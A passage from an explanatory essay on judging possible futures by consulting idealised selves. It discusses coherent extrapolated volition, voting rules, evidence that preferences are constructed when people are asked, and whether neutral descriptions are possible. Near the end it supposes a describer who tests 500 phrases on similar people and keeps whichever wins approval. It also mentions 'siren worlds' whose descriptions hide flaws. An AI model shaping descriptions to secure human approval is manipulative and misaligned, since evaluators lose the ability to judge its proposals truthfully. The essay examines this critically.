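If each self votes once for its favourite, the future with long lives wins with four votes, against three for the future with the most freedom and two for the kindest. If the kindest future then drops out and the selves vote again, the future with the most freedom wins by five to four. If each self instead gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, the kindest future wins with 11 points, against eight for each of the others. So choosing a voting rule would be another way to steer the verdict, even though every voter is fully informed. The nine selves could vote on which rule to use, but that vote would need a rule too.

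The evaluator could avoid a vote among ideal selves by deferring to the one who has kept most of their present values. But counting values ignores their importance, so an ideal self who kept ten minor tastes and lost one deep commitment could rank as closer to the evaluator than one who kept the commitment and lost the tastes. This rule would also give special weight to values that the evaluator holds partly through ignorance, which idealising was meant to correct.

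Alternatively, the actual person could choose which ideal self to trust. This respects their right to decide what kind of person to become, but they would be making the choice uninformed. They would have to rely on descriptions of the ideal selves, and each self has as many true descriptions as a future does.

Improving the evaluator in small steps may be safer. A person could trust a version of themselves who had slept well and studied the question for a month, and let that version choose the next improvement. The early steps seem easy to accept, because most people trust themselves more when they are rested and informed. The later steps again require hard choices, such as whether to read the novel.

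### How much disagreement matters

A person's ideal selves may still agree about much. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of him would devote the universe to producing helium, so doing that would be a mistake even if those versions disagreed about everything else. The nine selves in the table could also all reject a future full of torture, in which case the choice of voting rule wouldn't matter.

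*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* further argues that CEV can tolerate some errors and unclear cases because it is only a method for an AI system to find out roughly what people value. Philosophers, by contrast, use ideal advisors to define what is good for a person, and a definition needs to give a plausible answer in every case. This defence of CEV is reasonable if there is something definite to find out, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, who doubts that there is.

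Nobody has produced an ideal self, so nobody knows how much ideal selves would agree. Their agreement would probably be most useful for ruling out futures. This is valuable because the informed selves should reject a siren world once they can see what it hides. Their agreement would help less with choosing the best of several strange but decent futures. If the system were also searching for the future those selves would like best, it might spend most of its effort on cases where they disagreed.

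### Preferences formed while answering

So far, the critics have accepted that the actual evaluator has preferences and have questioned what would happen to them with more information. Some psychologists doubt that people have definite preferences to begin with. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known evidence in 1971, using pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
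|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 to win $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 to win $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. In Slovic and Lichtenstein's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to attend mainly to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. To set a price, they start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't adjust it enough. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the way they are asked affects the result.

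In its strong form, this thesis means that no verdict exists before the description. The economist Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky illustrated the idea with a baseball umpire who maintains that a pitch is nothing until he calls it. In its weak form, people do have preferences, but these are too imprecise to settle close cases. We can write the weak form as

$$\text{approve if } T + e(D) > 0, \qquad |e(D)| \le m$$

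Here *T* is the evaluator's underlying score for the future, *e*(*D*) is the amount by which description *D* shifts that score, and *m* is the largest shift in either direction that a complete and truthful description can cause. If *T* is greater than *m* or less than −*m*, every such description leads to the same verdict. On the strong form, the evaluator has no underlying score *T*.

The classic experiments fit the weak form well, because most of them use options that are close in value. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, and both programmes in the disease problem save an average of 200 people. If the risky programme had only a 1 in 100 chance of saving everybody, presumably few people would choose it under either wording.

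In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered more than three times as much for a cordless keyboard as those with the lowest, yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a trackball. An irrelevant number could change the price a lot without changing the order. If evaluators are similar, their ranking of two futures may reflect preferences they already had, while their judgment that a future is good enough to approve depends largely on how they were asked.

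An answer can also be unstable because the comparison is difficult. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* gives the example of people who choose health insurance or phone plans that leave them financially worse off than another available plan would. They presumably wanted to save money all along but failed to work out how.

The strong form is more plausible, though, when people judge a future, which is much harder than choosing a phone plan. Lichtenstein and Slovic expect people to construct preferences when the options are unfamiliar, when their desires conflict, and when they have to turn mixed feelings into a number. An evaluator of a distant society faces all three difficulties. They may have long held a firm view about children dying of disease but have none about living to 120 under rulers whom nobody can remove.

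### What a neutral description could be

On the weak form, neutral description is a realistic aim, because a description can shift the evaluator's score as long as the shift is smaller than the score's distance from zero. If a complete and truthful description can shift the score by at most three points, it can never lead the evaluator to approve a future worth less than −3. Frame-robust verdicts would help identify the futures outside this margin. The describer should then worry more about omissions than wording, because leaving self-government out of the description of the six-feature future shifts the total by five points.

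The strong form makes that aim impossible, because there is no earlier verdict for the description to preserve. A fully informed evaluator couldn't supply one either, since their verdict would depend on how they became informed. CEV would then partly determine what people come to want, while appearing to discover it. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about his own ideal selves. He can consult them, but he thinks he must ultimately decide for himself what to value and who to become.

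Each of the two forms could be right about a different part of the same future. The evaluator may already have a settled view of health but form their view of the recording machines as they read. A describer could aim to report on health without disturbing the evaluator's view of it, but any description of the machines would help shape the evaluator's view of them.

Some ways of describing the machines would still be better than others. A describer could write without knowing which words win approval, or could test 500 phrases on similar people and keep the most successful. Even an evaluator with no prior opinion about the machines could reasonably object to the second method and ask to start again with someone else's description.
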